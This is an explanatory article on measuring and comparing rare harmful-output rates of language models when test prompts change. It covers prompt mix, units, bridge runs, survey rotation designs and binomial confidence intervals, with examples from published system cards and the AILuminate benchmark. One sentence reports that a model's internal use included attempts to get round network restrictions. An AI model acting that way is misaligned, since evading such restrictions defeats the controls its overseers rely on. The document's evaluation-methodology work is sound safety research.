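# Comparing rates of rare harmful outputs when the test prompts change

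## What a harmful-output rate measures and why two of them may not compare

A harmful-output rate is the share of a language model's responses to a stated set of prompts that a stated grader labels harmful. Developers of chat models publish these rates in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model, and usually compare the new model's rate with that of an earlier one. Some report the share of harmless responses instead, so a harmless response rate of 98.76% means a harmful-output rate of 1.24%. The rates are small, and the differences between them are often even smaller. The tests also keep changing as companies revise their usage policies, old prompts become too easy, and evaluators write new ones. A lower rate in a new release may therefore come from a safer model or from a change in the test.

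In red teaming, where testers try to make a model misbehave, this kind of rate is called an attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, asked when two attack success rates can be meaningfully compared. They treat each published rate as an estimate of some underlying quantity, and they require both that it makes sense to compare the two quantities and that each rate is a valid measurement of its own. They give the analogy of a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one, a mismatch that adding more patients would not fix.

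### The rate as an average

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so ten runs of one prompt may yield nine refusals and one harmful answer. A grader (a person, a classifier or a second language model) labels each answer harmful or not. Let p(x) be the chance that one answer to prompt x is labeled harmful. The underlying rate is the average of p(x) over the target population, which is the full set of prompts or conversations that the rate should describe, such as one month's chat traffic. Evaluators can't observe that average directly, so they take a limited number of prompts, collect one or a few answers to each, and report the share labeled harmful.

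The definition of a harmful-output rate should include the grader because the evaluator has only the grader's labels to count. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish these labels from the verdicts an ideal expert would reach under the written policy. Safety claims are about the expert's verdicts. If the grader errs more often on one model's answers than on another's, two equally safe models can have different measured rates.

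It helps to sort the prompts into kinds, by topic, language, difficulty or the user's intent. If kind k makes up a share w_k of the prompts, and p_k is the average chance of a harmful response to prompts of that kind, the rate is

R = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

where the shares, which together form the prompt mix, add up to 1. Take an invented test in which 80% of the prompts ask bluntly for something forbidden and 20% hide the purpose behind a cover story. Suppose that the model gives a harmful answer to 0.5% of the blunt requests and to 6% of the disguised ones. Then R = 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 6% = 1.6%. Now let the evaluator shift the mix to 60% and 40% and leave the model alone. The rate becomes 0.3% + 2.4% = 2.7%. It has risen by more than two thirds, though the model's chance of answering any given prompt harmfully is exactly what it was.

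A published average depends on weights that somebody chose, often without drawing attention to the choice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, two chat models released that May, gives Opus 4's harmful-output rate on clearly forbidden requests as 2.08% in the standard mode and 1.06% with extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it answers. The overall figure of 1.57% is the plain average of the two, so it gives each mode a weight of one half and is correct for a population split evenly between them. For a population in which nine in ten users left extended thinking off, the correct rate would be 0.9 × 2.08% + 0.1 × 1.06%, or 1.98%.

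### Messages, conversations, users and attempts

A harmful-output rate also needs a unit, such as a response, a conversation or a user. Suppose that 0.1% of a model's responses are harmful and that responses are independent. A ten-response conversation then has about a 1% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰) of containing at least one harmful response, and a user who receives 300 responses in a month has about a 26% chance of seeing at least one. In practice, harmful responses cluster among the people who ask for them, so the share of users who see one would probably be lower, but the per-response rate alone is not enough to calculate how much lower.

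Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives results on suicide and self-harm in two of these units. Without a system prompt (an operator's standing instructions, placed before the conversation), 0.72% of the model's responses to single messages were harmful. In tests with whole conversations, the model behaved inappropriately at some point in 31% of them. The two tests also use different prompts and grading rules, so the difference in units explains only part of the gap.

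In red teaming, testers often attack the same prompt many times, so the measured rate also depends on how many tries they count. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examine a comparison by Huang and colleagues, who reported that their own attack succeeded on 89% of prompts and an older one on 31%. Huang and colleagues collected 392 answers to each prompt for their own attack and had a scoring model pick the worst for grading, but collected only one answer per prompt for the older attack. If a single answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 tries produce at least one harmful answer 98% of the time, so much of the newer attack's apparent advantage could come from the extra tries. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment, the rate for single answers stayed near 20% at all but the most random settings of the model, while the rate for at least one harmful answer in 49 climbed as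 randomness increased. More randomness had raised many prompts from practically no chance of a harmful answer to a small one, which barely changes the average over single answers but greatly increases the chance of at least one harmful answer in 49 tries.

The way results are combined into a rate can change the size of an improvement as well as the level of the rate. Anthropic reported two scores each for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4, both in standard mode, on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of jailbreaks (prompting tricks that get round a model's safety training). The share of prompts on which at least one technique worked fell from 31.95% for Sonnet 3.7 to 18.21% for Opus 4, a relative drop of 43%. The average over the three most successful techniques for each prompt fell from 8.09% to 7.14%, a relative drop of 12%.

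### Adversarial prompts and ordinary traffic

The 1.57% for Opus 4 is an average over simple prompts that clearly violate Anthropic's usage policy. Ordinary traffic contains few of those. Suppose that one message in a thousand is such a request, and that the model gives a harmful answer to 2% of these requests and to 0.001% of all other messages. The rate over all traffic is then about 0.003%. If a new model halves the rate on violating requests to 1%, the rate over all traffic falls to about 0.002%, which is a real gain for users but very hard to detect in a sample of ordinary conversations.

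Published figures from real use are scarce. Anthropic monitored its internal use of Opus 5 and found unwanted actions, such as attempts to get round network restrictions, in fewer than 0.01% of completions. Such actions differ from answering a forbidden request, so the figure gives at most a sense of scale.

A set of "harmful" prompts can also include harmless ones. Among 160 prompts that Chu and colleagues had written to violate providers' usage policies, Chouldechova and colleagues found requests for tips on adult dating apps. They judged that, of the ten prompts on political activities, one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if answered, seven were borderline and two were harmless. A model that helpfully answers the harmless prompts gets a worse score, and if an evaluator later removes them, the score improves with no change in the model.

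### Claude Opus 4, measured twice

For the May 2025 figure, Anthropic used tens of thousands of test prompts per model, in several languages, and an automatic grader that applied its rules policy by policy. Opus 4 had a harmless rate of 98.43% (±0.30). Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (August 2025), released with a modest update called Claude Opus 4.1, reports 98.76% (±0.29) for the new model and 97.27% (±0.43) for Opus 4. Anthropic explains there that it had added policy areas since May, refreshed a small subset of the prompts and, for this shorter evaluation, tested only in English. The second figure for Opus 4 implies that Anthropic did a bridge run, testing the earlier model on the new prompts so that both models had a result on the same set.

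Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September, repeats both August figures and adds a new one for Claude Sonnet 4, again in English only. Turned into harmful-output rates, the results are these:

| Test | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025, several languages | 1.57% (±0.30) | not yet released | 1.01% (±0.23) |
| August and September 2025, English only | 2.73% (±0.43) | 1.24% (±0.29) | 1.78% (±0.34) |

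The apparent improvement from Opus 4 to Opus 4.1 depends on which figures are compared. The figures from each model's own launch document show a fall from 1.57% to 1.24%, or 0.33 points. The margin for a difference between two independent estimates is the square root of the sum of their squared margins, here √(0.30² + 0.29²), or about ±0.42 points, so this fall is indistinguishable from no change. On the August set, the rate fell by more than half, from 2.73% to 1.24%. That fall of 1.49 points is nearly three times its margin of about ±0.52.

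The second subtraction is the reliable one because both models took the same test, and it is the comparison Anthropic made. Its margin of error is probably too wide, because it treats the two results as independent even though both models answered the same prompts. A prompt-by-prompt analysis would usually give a narrower margin.

A third subtraction gives zero. In May Anthropic also reported results for Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards on, which are extra protections that blocked every harmful answer to the biology prompts. The harmless rate with them on was 98.76% (±0.27), the same as the later figure for Opus 4.1. Anthropic does not state in the addendum whether those safeguards were on during the August test. Someone who used the wrong row of the May table would conclude that the update had changed nothing.

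All of this depends on the meaning of "±", which Anthropic does not define beside these tables. It is most likely a 95% margin. In the addendum, Anthropic labels the error bars on several other results as 95% confidence intervals. Its card for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, describes 93 conversation tests over ten risk areas, each run ten times, which makes about 93 conversations per area if the areas are of similar size. For a failure rate of 22%, a 95% margin on 93 conversations is about 8 points, and Anthropic printed ±8%. Even if the "±" in the single-message tables were one standard error, which is a little over half as wide as a 95% margin, the fall on the August set would be 1.49 points with a margin of about ±1.02, which still excludes zero.

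So Opus 4.1 very probably did better on this test. The rise in Opus 4's rate from 1.57% to 2.73% remains unexplained. That increase of 1.16 points, with a margin of about ±0.52, is too large to put down to chance. Sonnet 4's rate also rose, from 1.01% to 1.78%. Both rates grew by a factor of about 1.75, which suggests that the cause was the test rather than anything peculiar to Opus 4. The increases were less alike with extended thinking on, when Opus 4's rate grew by a factor of 2.2 and Sonnet 4's by a factor of 1.7.

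Dropping the other languages is an obvious possible cause of the increase, but these cards give no rates by language for Opus 4. Anthropic later published such rates for some models. Opus 4.1's harmful-output rate was 1.24% in English and 0.86% over six languages. If Opus 4 had the same pattern, switching to English alone would have raised its rate from 1.57% to about 2.3%, which is more than half of the increase. The pattern varies between models, though. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 0.69% in English and 1.13% over the six languages, so it was lower than Opus 4.1's in English but higher overall. The effects of the refreshed prompts and the added policy areas are just as hard to assess, because Anthropic published neither the rate for each policy area nor the rate on the prompts that both versions of the test share. It mentions no change to the automatic grader between May and August, but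 does not rule one out. The safeguards are an unlikely cause, since switching them on should have lowered the rate.

In the addendum, Anthropic warns that absolute scores from a different evaluation, an automated audit of the models' behaviour in simulated scenarios, depend heavily on the mix of scenarios and that readers should not rely on them, though the relative scores remain interpretable. The same caution applies to the single-message rates, and it has become more necessary. Anthropic reported a harmful-output rate of 0.22% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and 3.66% for Opus 5, without a system prompt, in July 2026. It noted in July that results for earlier models differ from those in earlier cards "due to routine evaluation updates". On the July test, Claude Opus 4.8 had a rate of 2.54%, so the rise from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 was 1.12 percentage points. The July table does not include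 Opus 4.5, so nobody outside the company can work out how much of the seventeenfold difference between the Opus 4.5 and Opus 5 rates comes from changes to the test.

Two published rates can differ for four reasons. The model, its system prompt or its safeguards may have changed. The prompts may have changed, either in the mix of kinds or in difficulty within a kind. The grader may have labeled the same response differently from one evaluation to the next. The difference may also be due to chance, since another draw of prompts and responses would have given a somewhat different count. As far as Anthropic has reported, Opus 4 did not change between May and August 2025, and chance is too weak to explain the 1.16-point difference. That leaves the prompts and the grader, and the published figures don't show how much each contributed.

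## Same prompts, fresh prompts or a partly renewed set

An evaluator testing a new model can reuse the old prompts, find new ones, or keep some and replace the rest. Survey statisticians face the same choice about respondents whenever they repeat a survey. Their results apply fairly well here if we treat prompts as respondents and model versions as survey dates.

### Three survey designs

A panel survey interviews the same people every time. A repeated cross-section draws new people every time. A rotating panel keeps part of the sample and replaces the rest. The US Current Population Survey, which measures employment, is a rotating panel that interviews each household for four months, leaves it out for eight and then interviews it for four more. Cantwell, in *Rotation Designs and Composite Estimation in Sample Surveys*, puts the overlap at 75% from one month to the next and 50% from one month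 to the same month a year later.

The best design depends on the kind of change a researcher wants to measure. *A framework for sample size calculations in longitudinal surveys* (Elkasabi, Suzer-Gurtekin and Chen, 2023), building on a 1987 paper by Duncan and Kalton, separates net change, the change in a population's overall figure, from gross change, the change in its individual members. It gives the example of US poverty in the 1970s, when the official rate barely moved although the same families did not stay poor.

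Two models can also fail at the same rate but on different prompts. Suppose each gives a harmful answer to 100 prompts in 10,000. An evaluator who used fresh prompts for the second model would report no change. On a fixed set, the evaluator might find that the models share only 40 failures, so the second model avoids 60 of the first model's failures and adds 60 new ones. Some of that difference is chance, though. If a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 200 prompts harmfully, two runs would produce about 100 failures each, with only about 50 in common.

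A fixed set can't show what is happening to users as their requests change. If users start sending twice as many disguised requests, the rate over real traffic may rise while the rate on the fixed set falls. Fresh samples pick up the rise if the evaluator draws them at random from the traffic. Prompts that staff write from scratch are also fresh, but they represent only what the staff thought of. A partly renewed set gives some information on both questions, with fewer prompts for each.

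Fresh samples also allow comparisons within parts of the population. Deaton (1985), in *Panel data from time series of cross-sections*, proposed tracking the average for a group, such as everyone born in a given year, across surveys that each reach different people. An evaluator could track medical questions in Spanish the same way. The method needs groups with stable membership, such as people who share a birth year. A group called "jailbreaks" may not be stable, because it may contain crude tricks one year and much subtler ones the next.

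Kish (1998), in *Space/Time Variations and Rolling Samples*, favoured samples without overlap because they can be combined into a larger sample. Twelve monthly samples of 5,000 fresh prompts contain 60,000 different prompts, so a language with 1% of the traffic contributes about 600 of them, compared with 50 in a fixed set of 5,000. The pooled result describes a single model only if the developer served that model all year. Kish (1990), in *Rolling samples and Censuses*, also described a split panel, which combines a permanent core with a new portion each time. A permanent core is a weakness in model testing because any damage to it accumulates, whereas every prompt in a rotating set is eventually replaced.

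### How overlap narrows the margin of error

Reusing prompts makes an estimate of change more precise. A prompt that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the next, and this shared difficulty cancels out when the evaluator subtracts one rate from the other. Let V₁ and V₂ be the variances of the two estimated rates (a variance is the square of a standard error), P the share of prompts kept, and ρ the correlation between the two models' outcomes on the kept prompts. If both samples are the same size, the variance of the estimated change is

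V₁ + V₂ − 2Pρ√(V₁V₂)

*On reuse of clusters in repeated studies* (Kolenikov and Angeles, 2005) shows that the formula simplifies to 2V(1 − Pρ) when both variances equal V. For any positive ρ, the formula gives the lowest variance when P is 1.

For a worked case, take 10,000 prompts per model, one answer to each, measured rates of 1.0% and 0.8%, and a ρ of 0.5.

| Share of prompts kept (P) | Standard error of the change | 95% margin |
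|---|---|---|
| 0 (all fresh) | 0.134 points | ±0.26 points |
| 0.5 (half kept) | 0.116 points | ±0.23 points |
| 1 (all kept) | 0.095 points | ±0.19 points |

The fall of 0.20 points is larger than its margin of error only if the evaluator keeps every prompt. To reach the same precision with fresh prompts, the evaluator would need about 20,000 per model.

The gain depends entirely on ρ. For yes-or-no outcomes, Elkasabi and colleagues calculate ρ from the share of units that have the characteristic on both occasions. In the worked case, the earlier model failed on 100 prompts and the new one on 80, so a ρ of 0.5 means that about 45 prompts drew a harmful answer from both. If the failures had fallen on prompts at random, the models would have shared about one, ρ would have been close to zero, and keeping the prompts would have gained nothing. Correlations in surveys also vary widely. Cantwell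 considers 0.8 realistic for employment, about 0.5 for unemployment, and 0.2 or even zero for some other characteristics.

Randomness in a language model's individual answers lowers ρ, and averaging several answers per prompt raises it again. If 2% of prompts have a 50% chance of a harmful answer and the rest have none, the correlation between two runs of the same model is about 0.5 with one answer per prompt and about 0.9 with ten.

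With a half-renewed set, subtracting one overall rate from the other wastes some information. The kept half and the renewed half each give an estimate of the change, and the kept half's estimate is more precise. Survey statisticians call a weighted combination of the two a composite estimator. With equal variances and a ρ of 0.5, the best combination gives the kept half two thirds of the weight, which cuts the variance by a further 11%. Kolenikov and Angeles find that the composite estimator reduces the variance by more than 20% only when ρ is above about 0.63. An extra drawback for prompts is that it gives more weight to the half that developers have had more time to train on.

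Cost also favours keeping prompts. In a survey of individuals, finding the same person again usually costs more than interviewing a new one. Kolenikov and Angeles show that a panel is then worthwhile only if ρ is high enough to justify the extra cost. They also analyse the case where returning to old units is cheaper, but consider it implausible for surveys of individuals. That case is normal for prompts, because nobody has to find, write or check a stored prompt again. On precision and cost alone, then, an evaluator would never replace a prompt.

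### How a fixed set wears out

The case for replacing prompts is that old ones stop measuring what they used to measure, most directly when models are trained on them. MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops AI benchmarks, warns that developers can train on public test prompts, and that even companies with policies against it struggle to keep the prompts out of ever larger training sets. A developer can also make a private set less informative without copying any prompts, by writing new training examples around the failures it revealed. This may be good safety work, but it will probably lower the rate of harmful outputs more on the old set than on similar prompts the developer never saw.

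A prompt set also becomes less useful as models stop giving harmful answers to it. If 9,000 of 10,000 prompts no longer draw a harmful answer from any current model, keeping them divides both the measured difference between two models and its margin of error by ten. The comparison is just as conclusive, but the evaluator collects ten times as many answers as it needs. Removing those prompts would raise every model's rate tenfold without any change in behaviour. The comparison fails only when the remaining 1,000 prompts also stop drawing harmful answers, because the set can then no longer distinguish the models.

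Requests also change as users find new tricks, products gain new functions and companies revise their policies, so a prompt set that resembled real use when it was written gradually stops resembling it. A model may improve steadily on the old prompts without improving at all on the requests that people send now.

MLCommons cites a rough measure of the problem from BenchRisk, a framework that scores benchmarks against 57 ways they can fail. The median longevity score among 26 AI benchmarks was 5 out of 100, while MLCommons' own safety benchmark, AILuminate, scored 75. The scores measure how well a benchmark's design keeps it from becoming less reliable over time, so they don't show how far any particular harmful-output rate has drifted.

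Survey researchers face two similar problems when they interview the same people repeatedly. One is panel conditioning, in which taking part in earlier rounds changes what people do or report later. For example, a family may apply for a benefit because an interviewer asked about it. The other is attrition, in which people drop out and those who stay may differ from those who leave. In *A Review of Methodological Research Pertinent to Longitudinal Survey Design*, Lynn, Buck and colleagues (2005) found that researchers knew little about conditioning, partly because they could seldom separate its effects from those of attrition.

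Stored prompts avoid some of these difficulties because, unlike survey households, they can't move or refuse an interview, and their text stays the same. However, models change through training, and a leaked prompt can affect every developer's later models at once. The Current Population Survey gives households eight months off to reduce the burden on them, but a break doesn't make a prompt fresh again once it has entered the training data. Answering a prompt does not by itself alter a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, so using a prompt does no damage unless somebody keeps it and trains on it.

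Attrition has a closer counterpart when evaluators remove prompts from their sets. If they remove the prompts that every model passes, the set becomes harder and the rate goes up. If they remove the prompts on which graders disagree, they may lose the borderline cases that matter most. Lynn and colleagues caution that as a panel evolves, it can become unclear what population it still represents. The same applies to a prompt set after several rounds of edits, unless the evaluator records which prompts were removed and why.

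### Running the earlier model on the new prompts

Surveys can't send this year's questionnaire to last year's population. An evaluator can do something very close to it with a bridge run, which removes much of the conflict between fresh prompts and comparable results. The total difference between two published rates then splits into two parts:

(new model, new prompts) − (earlier model, old prompts)
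= [(new model, new prompts) − (earlier model, new prompts)]
+ [(earlier model, new prompts) − (earlier model, old prompts)]

The upper bracket is the difference between the models on one set of prompts. The lower bracket is the effect of changing the test, including the grader if that changed too. For Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, the change of test hid most of the improvement. Because both models answer the same new prompts, P is 1 for the comparison between them, even if the evaluator replaced the whole set.

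If the set is only partly new, a bridge run can also help to detect wear. Take these invented rates:

| | Kept prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| New model | 0.4% | 1.4% |

The earlier model's results suggest that the new prompts are somewhat harder, but that can't explain why the new model's rate is 60% lower than the earlier model's on the kept prompts and only 7% lower on the new ones. Training on the kept prompts, or on close copies of them, would produce this pattern. New prompts on topics where the developer made no progress would also produce it, so the test works best when the kept and new prompts cover the same kinds of request in similar proportions.

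A bridge run requires the earlier model to be available. Outside evaluators depend on the developer to keep serving it, while the developer can run it for as long as it has the weights and compatible software. The settings must also match those of the original run: the system prompt, the amount of randomness, any extended thinking, the limit on answer length and any filters between the model and the user. The evaluator can check this by first rerunning the earlier model on a sample of the old prompts. If the rate differs from the old one by more than sampling error, then the settings, the model or the grader must have changed.

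If the earlier model is no longer available, the evaluator can still run the new model on the old prompts. This requires only the stored prompts and the same grading method, but anything that may have made the old prompts a less reliable test could distort the comparison.

The way evaluators choose new prompts can also bias a bridge run against the earlier model. They often look for new prompts by attacking the model they already have. Suppose two equally safe models each fail on 100 of 10,000 candidate prompts, and 45 of those failures are common to both. If the evaluators keep only the 100 prompts the earlier model failed on, the new model will fail on 45 of them and look more than twice as safe. Running both models again doesn't remove the bias, because the set still concentrates on the earlier model's weaknesses. Evaluators need to choose prompts without regard to either model's answers,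 or search equally hard for weaknesses in both.

Chains of bridge runs also need care. Suppose model B halves model A's rate on one set, from 2% to 1%, and model C halves B's rate on a harder set, from 3% to 1.5%. Adding the two falls gives 2.5 points, more than A's entire rate on the first set. Multiplying the ratios puts C's rate at a quarter of A's, which is more sensible but holds only if B would also have halved A's rate on the harder set. Each link also adds sampling error, so a direct run of A on the newest prompts is better if A is still available.

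### Shared prompts and the plan for AILuminate

Educational testing has long dealt with a version of this problem, because candidates in different years sit different papers and examiners can't recall last year's candidates. Their usual method is item response theory, which models each answer as the result of a trait of the person and the properties of the question. For safety tests, a simple version is

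ln[p / (1 − p)] = a(b − θ)

where p is the chance of a harmful answer, θ the model's level of safety, b the difficulty of the prompt, and a its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates safer models from less safe ones. A prompt on which safe and unsafe models perform alike has an a near zero and adds almost no information.

Prompts that appear in both an old and a new set can put the two sets on one scale. For simplicity, let a be 1 throughout and let all prompts within a group be equally hard. Suppose the earlier model, tested last year, gave harmful answers to 2% of the shared prompts and the new model does so for 1%. The earlier model's odds of a harmful answer are then about 2.02 times the new model's. If the new model's rate is 3% on the prompts that are new this year, multiplying its odds by 2.02 gives an estimated rate of about 5.9% for the earlier model on those prompts, so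 the earlier model does not have to be run again.

The estimate is biased if the new model was trained on the shared prompts. If its rate on equally hard unseen prompts would be 1.6% rather than 1%, the earlier model's implied rate drops from 5.9% to 3.7%. The estimate is also imprecise when failures are rare. With 1,000 shared prompts, rates of 2% and 1% are 20 failures and 10. If we treat the two counts as independent, the 95% interval for the ratio of odds runs from about 0.9 to 4.3, and the earlier model's implied rate could be about 3% to 12%. The method also assumes that one number can describe a model's safety, which is false if a new model handles questions about weapons better and questions about self-harm worse. A bridge run avoids all of these assumptions, so shared prompts are most useful when the earlier model is no longer available.

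AILuminate is the most prominent candidate here for such methods. Its first version has 24,000 human-written prompts in 12 hazard categories. MLCommons keeps the prompts private and holds reserve sets that can replace them. In an April 2026 plan, it proposed replacing prompts based on measurements of each one rather than on a fixed schedule. A prompt would become a candidate for retirement when it stopped distinguishing between models, when nearly every model passed it, or when its results began to duplicate those of other prompts. MLCommons says it is adopting an approach based on item response theory for these measurements.

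After each change, the system would recalculate how well the set covers the 12 categories, how difficulty is spread and how varied the language is. Any gaps would determine the specifications for the next batch of prompts. MLCommons expects this to keep the set's overall properties steady as individual prompts are added and removed. That is a reasonable aim, but it requires knowing how hard each new prompt is, which is difficult to learn when failures are rare. If ten models each answer a prompt once, there will most likely be no harmful answers, whether the chance per answer is 1% or 0.1%.

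MLCommons's private prompts still pass through the providers' systems during testing, so their secrecy depends partly on the providers not storing them for training. MLCommons submits the prompts through channels that the providers have approved, because thousands of dangerous-looking requests would otherwise set off the providers' abuse detection.

The April plan leaves out most of what a reader would need to compare scores across a rotation. MLCommons gave no figure for the share of prompts it will keep each time, did not say whether it will keep a common group to link the sets, and did not commit to running earlier models on the new prompts. It promised a paper with the full framework, including the criteria for selecting prompts, but the contents it listed did not include an explanation of how it will link scores from before and after a rotation.

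## Sampling error when harmful outputs are rare

Suppose an evaluator tests two models with the same prompt mix and grader, draws a separate random sample of prompts for each model from one population, and collects one answer per prompt. The two measured rates will probably differ by chance, even if the models are identical. When harmful outputs are rare, this sampling error is large compared with the rates, and the usual way of calculating it becomes unreliable.

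### Precision depends on the number of harmful outputs

If a model's true rate is p, the standard error of a rate measured on n independent prompts is √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the relative standard error, √((1 − p)/(np)). When p is small, 1 − p is close to 1 and the expression is roughly 1/√(np). Since np is the number of harmful outputs the evaluator can expect to find,

relative standard error ≈ 1/√(number of harmful outputs found)

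A rate estimated from 25 harmful outputs has a relative standard error of about 20%, whether those outputs came from 5,000 prompts or 500,000. The 95% margin is about twice as wide, so the true rate could plausibly be 40% higher or lower than the measured one. Halving that margin requires 100 harmful outputs, or four times as many prompts at the same rate.

It therefore makes sense to set the margin of error in proportion to the rate, as McGrath and Burke (2021) propose in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*. A common planning rule assumes a rate of 50% and a fixed margin, which gives 600 prompts for a margin of 4 percentage points. If the true rate is 0.1%, more than half of samples that size will contain no harmful output, and the usual 95% interval will contain the true rate only 45% of the time. McGrath and Burke recommend a margin between 10% and 50% of the rate. The sample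 must then be large enough to expect roughly 380 harmful outputs for the narrowest margin, or 15 for the widest. At a rate of 0.1%, a margin of 40% of the rate requires about 24,000 prompts.

### Intervals for one rare rate

A method for calculating 95% confidence intervals should produce an interval that contains the true rate in 95% of repeated samples. The percentage it actually achieves is called its coverage. The usual interval, called the Wald or normal interval, is the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is calculated using the measured rate in place of the unknown true rate, p. For 2 harmful outputs in 1,000 prompts, it runs from −0.08% to 0.48%, though a rate can't be negative. For no harmful outputs, it runs from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the true rate is certain to be zero.

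The Wald interval's coverage is also erratic. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) gives an example in which the true rate is 0.5% and coverage falls from 94.5% with 591 prompts to 79.2% with 592. About 15% of samples contain exactly one harmful output. For those samples, the interval's upper limit is just above 0.5% at 591 prompts and just below it at 592, so adding one prompt makes all of their intervals miss the true rate.

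Three other intervals perform better. Below, k is the number of harmful outputs, p̂ = k/n is the measured rate and z is 1.96.

The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval is calculated directly from the binomial distribution. If a test finds k harmful outputs, the lower limit is the true rate at which 2.5% of tests of the same size would find k or more, and the upper limit is the rate at which 2.5% would find k or fewer. The interval contains the true rate in at least 95% of tests, and usually more, so it is wider than necessary.

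The Wilson interval keeps the normal approximation but tests each candidate rate with the standard error which that rate would imply. Its limits are

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

When harmful outputs are rare, an evaluator can calculate approximate 95% confidence limits for their rate from the count. If k of n outputs are harmful, the limits are about (k + 1.92 ± 1.96√(k + 0.96)) / n.

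The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian. Updating a standard prior that assumes little about the rate with the data gives a beta distribution with parameters k + ½ and n − k + ½. The 95% interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of that distribution.

For 10,000 prompts, the four methods give these intervals:

| Harmful outputs | Normal | Clopper-Pearson | Wilson | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
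| 0 | 0 to 0% | 0 to 0.037% | 0 to 0.038% | 0 to 0.025% |
| 5 | 0.006 to 0.094% | 0.016 to 0.117% | 0.021 to 0.117% | 0.019 to 0.110% |
| 20 | 0.112 to 0.288% | 0.122 to 0.309% | 0.130 to 0.309% | 0.126 to 0.303% |

The last three intervals agree closely at 20 harmful outputs. McGrath and Burke find that even the normal interval performs much like the others once the sample is large enough that the margin is below half the rate. Across the rates they tested, the Wilson interval needed the fewest prompts to keep both coverage and relative margin within their limits.

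The choice of interval matters more when the evaluator finds only a few harmful outputs. Brown and colleagues recommend Wilson or Jeffreys for small samples, but note that the coverage of both drops sharply at rates very close to zero. If the true rate is 1.7 per 100,000 and the evaluator tests 10,000 prompts, about 16% of samples will contain at least one harmful output. The Wilson lower limit for a single harmful output is about 1.8 per 100,000, so the intervals from all of those samples lie entirely above the true rate, and coverage is only 84%. Clopper-Pearson is a sensible default for claiming that a model's rate is below some limit, because it errs on the cautious side.

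### When the evaluator finds nothing

If a model's true rate is p, the chance of no harmful output in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had not seen a particular complication in a sample of more than 30 patients. An evaluator who finds no harmful output in 3,000 prompts can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%.

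The rule of three gives a one-sided limit, with the whole 5% chance of error on one side. The two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval allows only 2.5% on each side, so its upper limit is higher, at about 3.7/n, or 0.12% for 3,000 prompts. Either limit is correct if the evaluator states which one they used.

Widely used test sets are often too small for a clean result, meaning one with no harmful outputs, to rule out a low rate of harm. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates a one-sided upper limit of 0.57% on the rate of harmful outputs when none appear in 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench test set. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would produce a clean result on that test 59% of the time. A clean result is also weak evidence that the rate has halved from 0.1% to 0.05%, because it is 77% as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one. It is good evidence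 against a rate as high as 1%, since a model with that rate would produce a clean result only 0.5% of the time.

The rule of three is a poor tool for comparing models. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that decision-makers who use it to compare interventions may reach incoherent assessments. Suppose the earlier model gives no harmful answers to 3,000 prompts and the new model gives none to 10,000. The rule gives upper limits of 0.1% and 0.03%, but the difference comes entirely from the number of prompts, so it is not evidence that the new model is safer.

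*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance of harm for a single prompt and reports that some prompts produce a harmful answer only after 10,000 or more attempts. One answer reveals almost nothing about the chance of harm for such a prompt, but sampling one answer to each of many prompts still gives an unbiased estimate of the average rate.

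*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies the Clopper-Pearson interval to repeated answers to one fixed prompt. If none of the answers is harmful, the interval's lower limit is zero, however many answers are collected. The paper therefore adds a search for harmful answers. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each candidate, so its possible answers form a tree whose branches have known probabilities. The search favours branches on which the model's internal activity resembles its activity during harmful answers, and it adds up the probabilities of the harmful branches it finds. This total cannot exceed the true chance of harm as the chosen grader defines it, so it is a lower limit that holds with certainty rather than with 95% confidence.

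In one test, Nazeri and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, for the best ways to rob a bank. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling found no harmful answers and gave an interval of 0 to 10% for the chance of one. The search showed that the chance was at least 1.3 in a million. This proves that the model can give a harmful answer, but it doesn't lower the 10% upper limit. A lower limit is also little use for comparing models. If the search finds harmful branches with a total probability of 2 in a million for one model and 1 in a million for another, the second model may simply have more of its harmful answers on branches that the search never reached. Nazeri and colleagues plan to extend the method from single prompts to whole distributions of prompts.

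### Testing the difference between two counts

Suppose the earlier model gives 20 harmful outputs on 10,000 prompts and the new model gives 10 on another 10,000. The measured rate has halved, from 0.20% to 0.10%. To test whether chance could explain the drop, an evaluator can take the total of 30 harmful outputs as fixed and ask how they would split between the models if the true rates were equal.

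Fisher's exact test treats the 30 as a random selection from all 20,000 answers. With k₁ and k₂ harmful outputs in samples of n₁ and n₂, and C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items from n, the probability of a particular split is

C(n₁, k₁) × C(n₂, k₂) / C(n₁ + n₂, k₁ + k₂)

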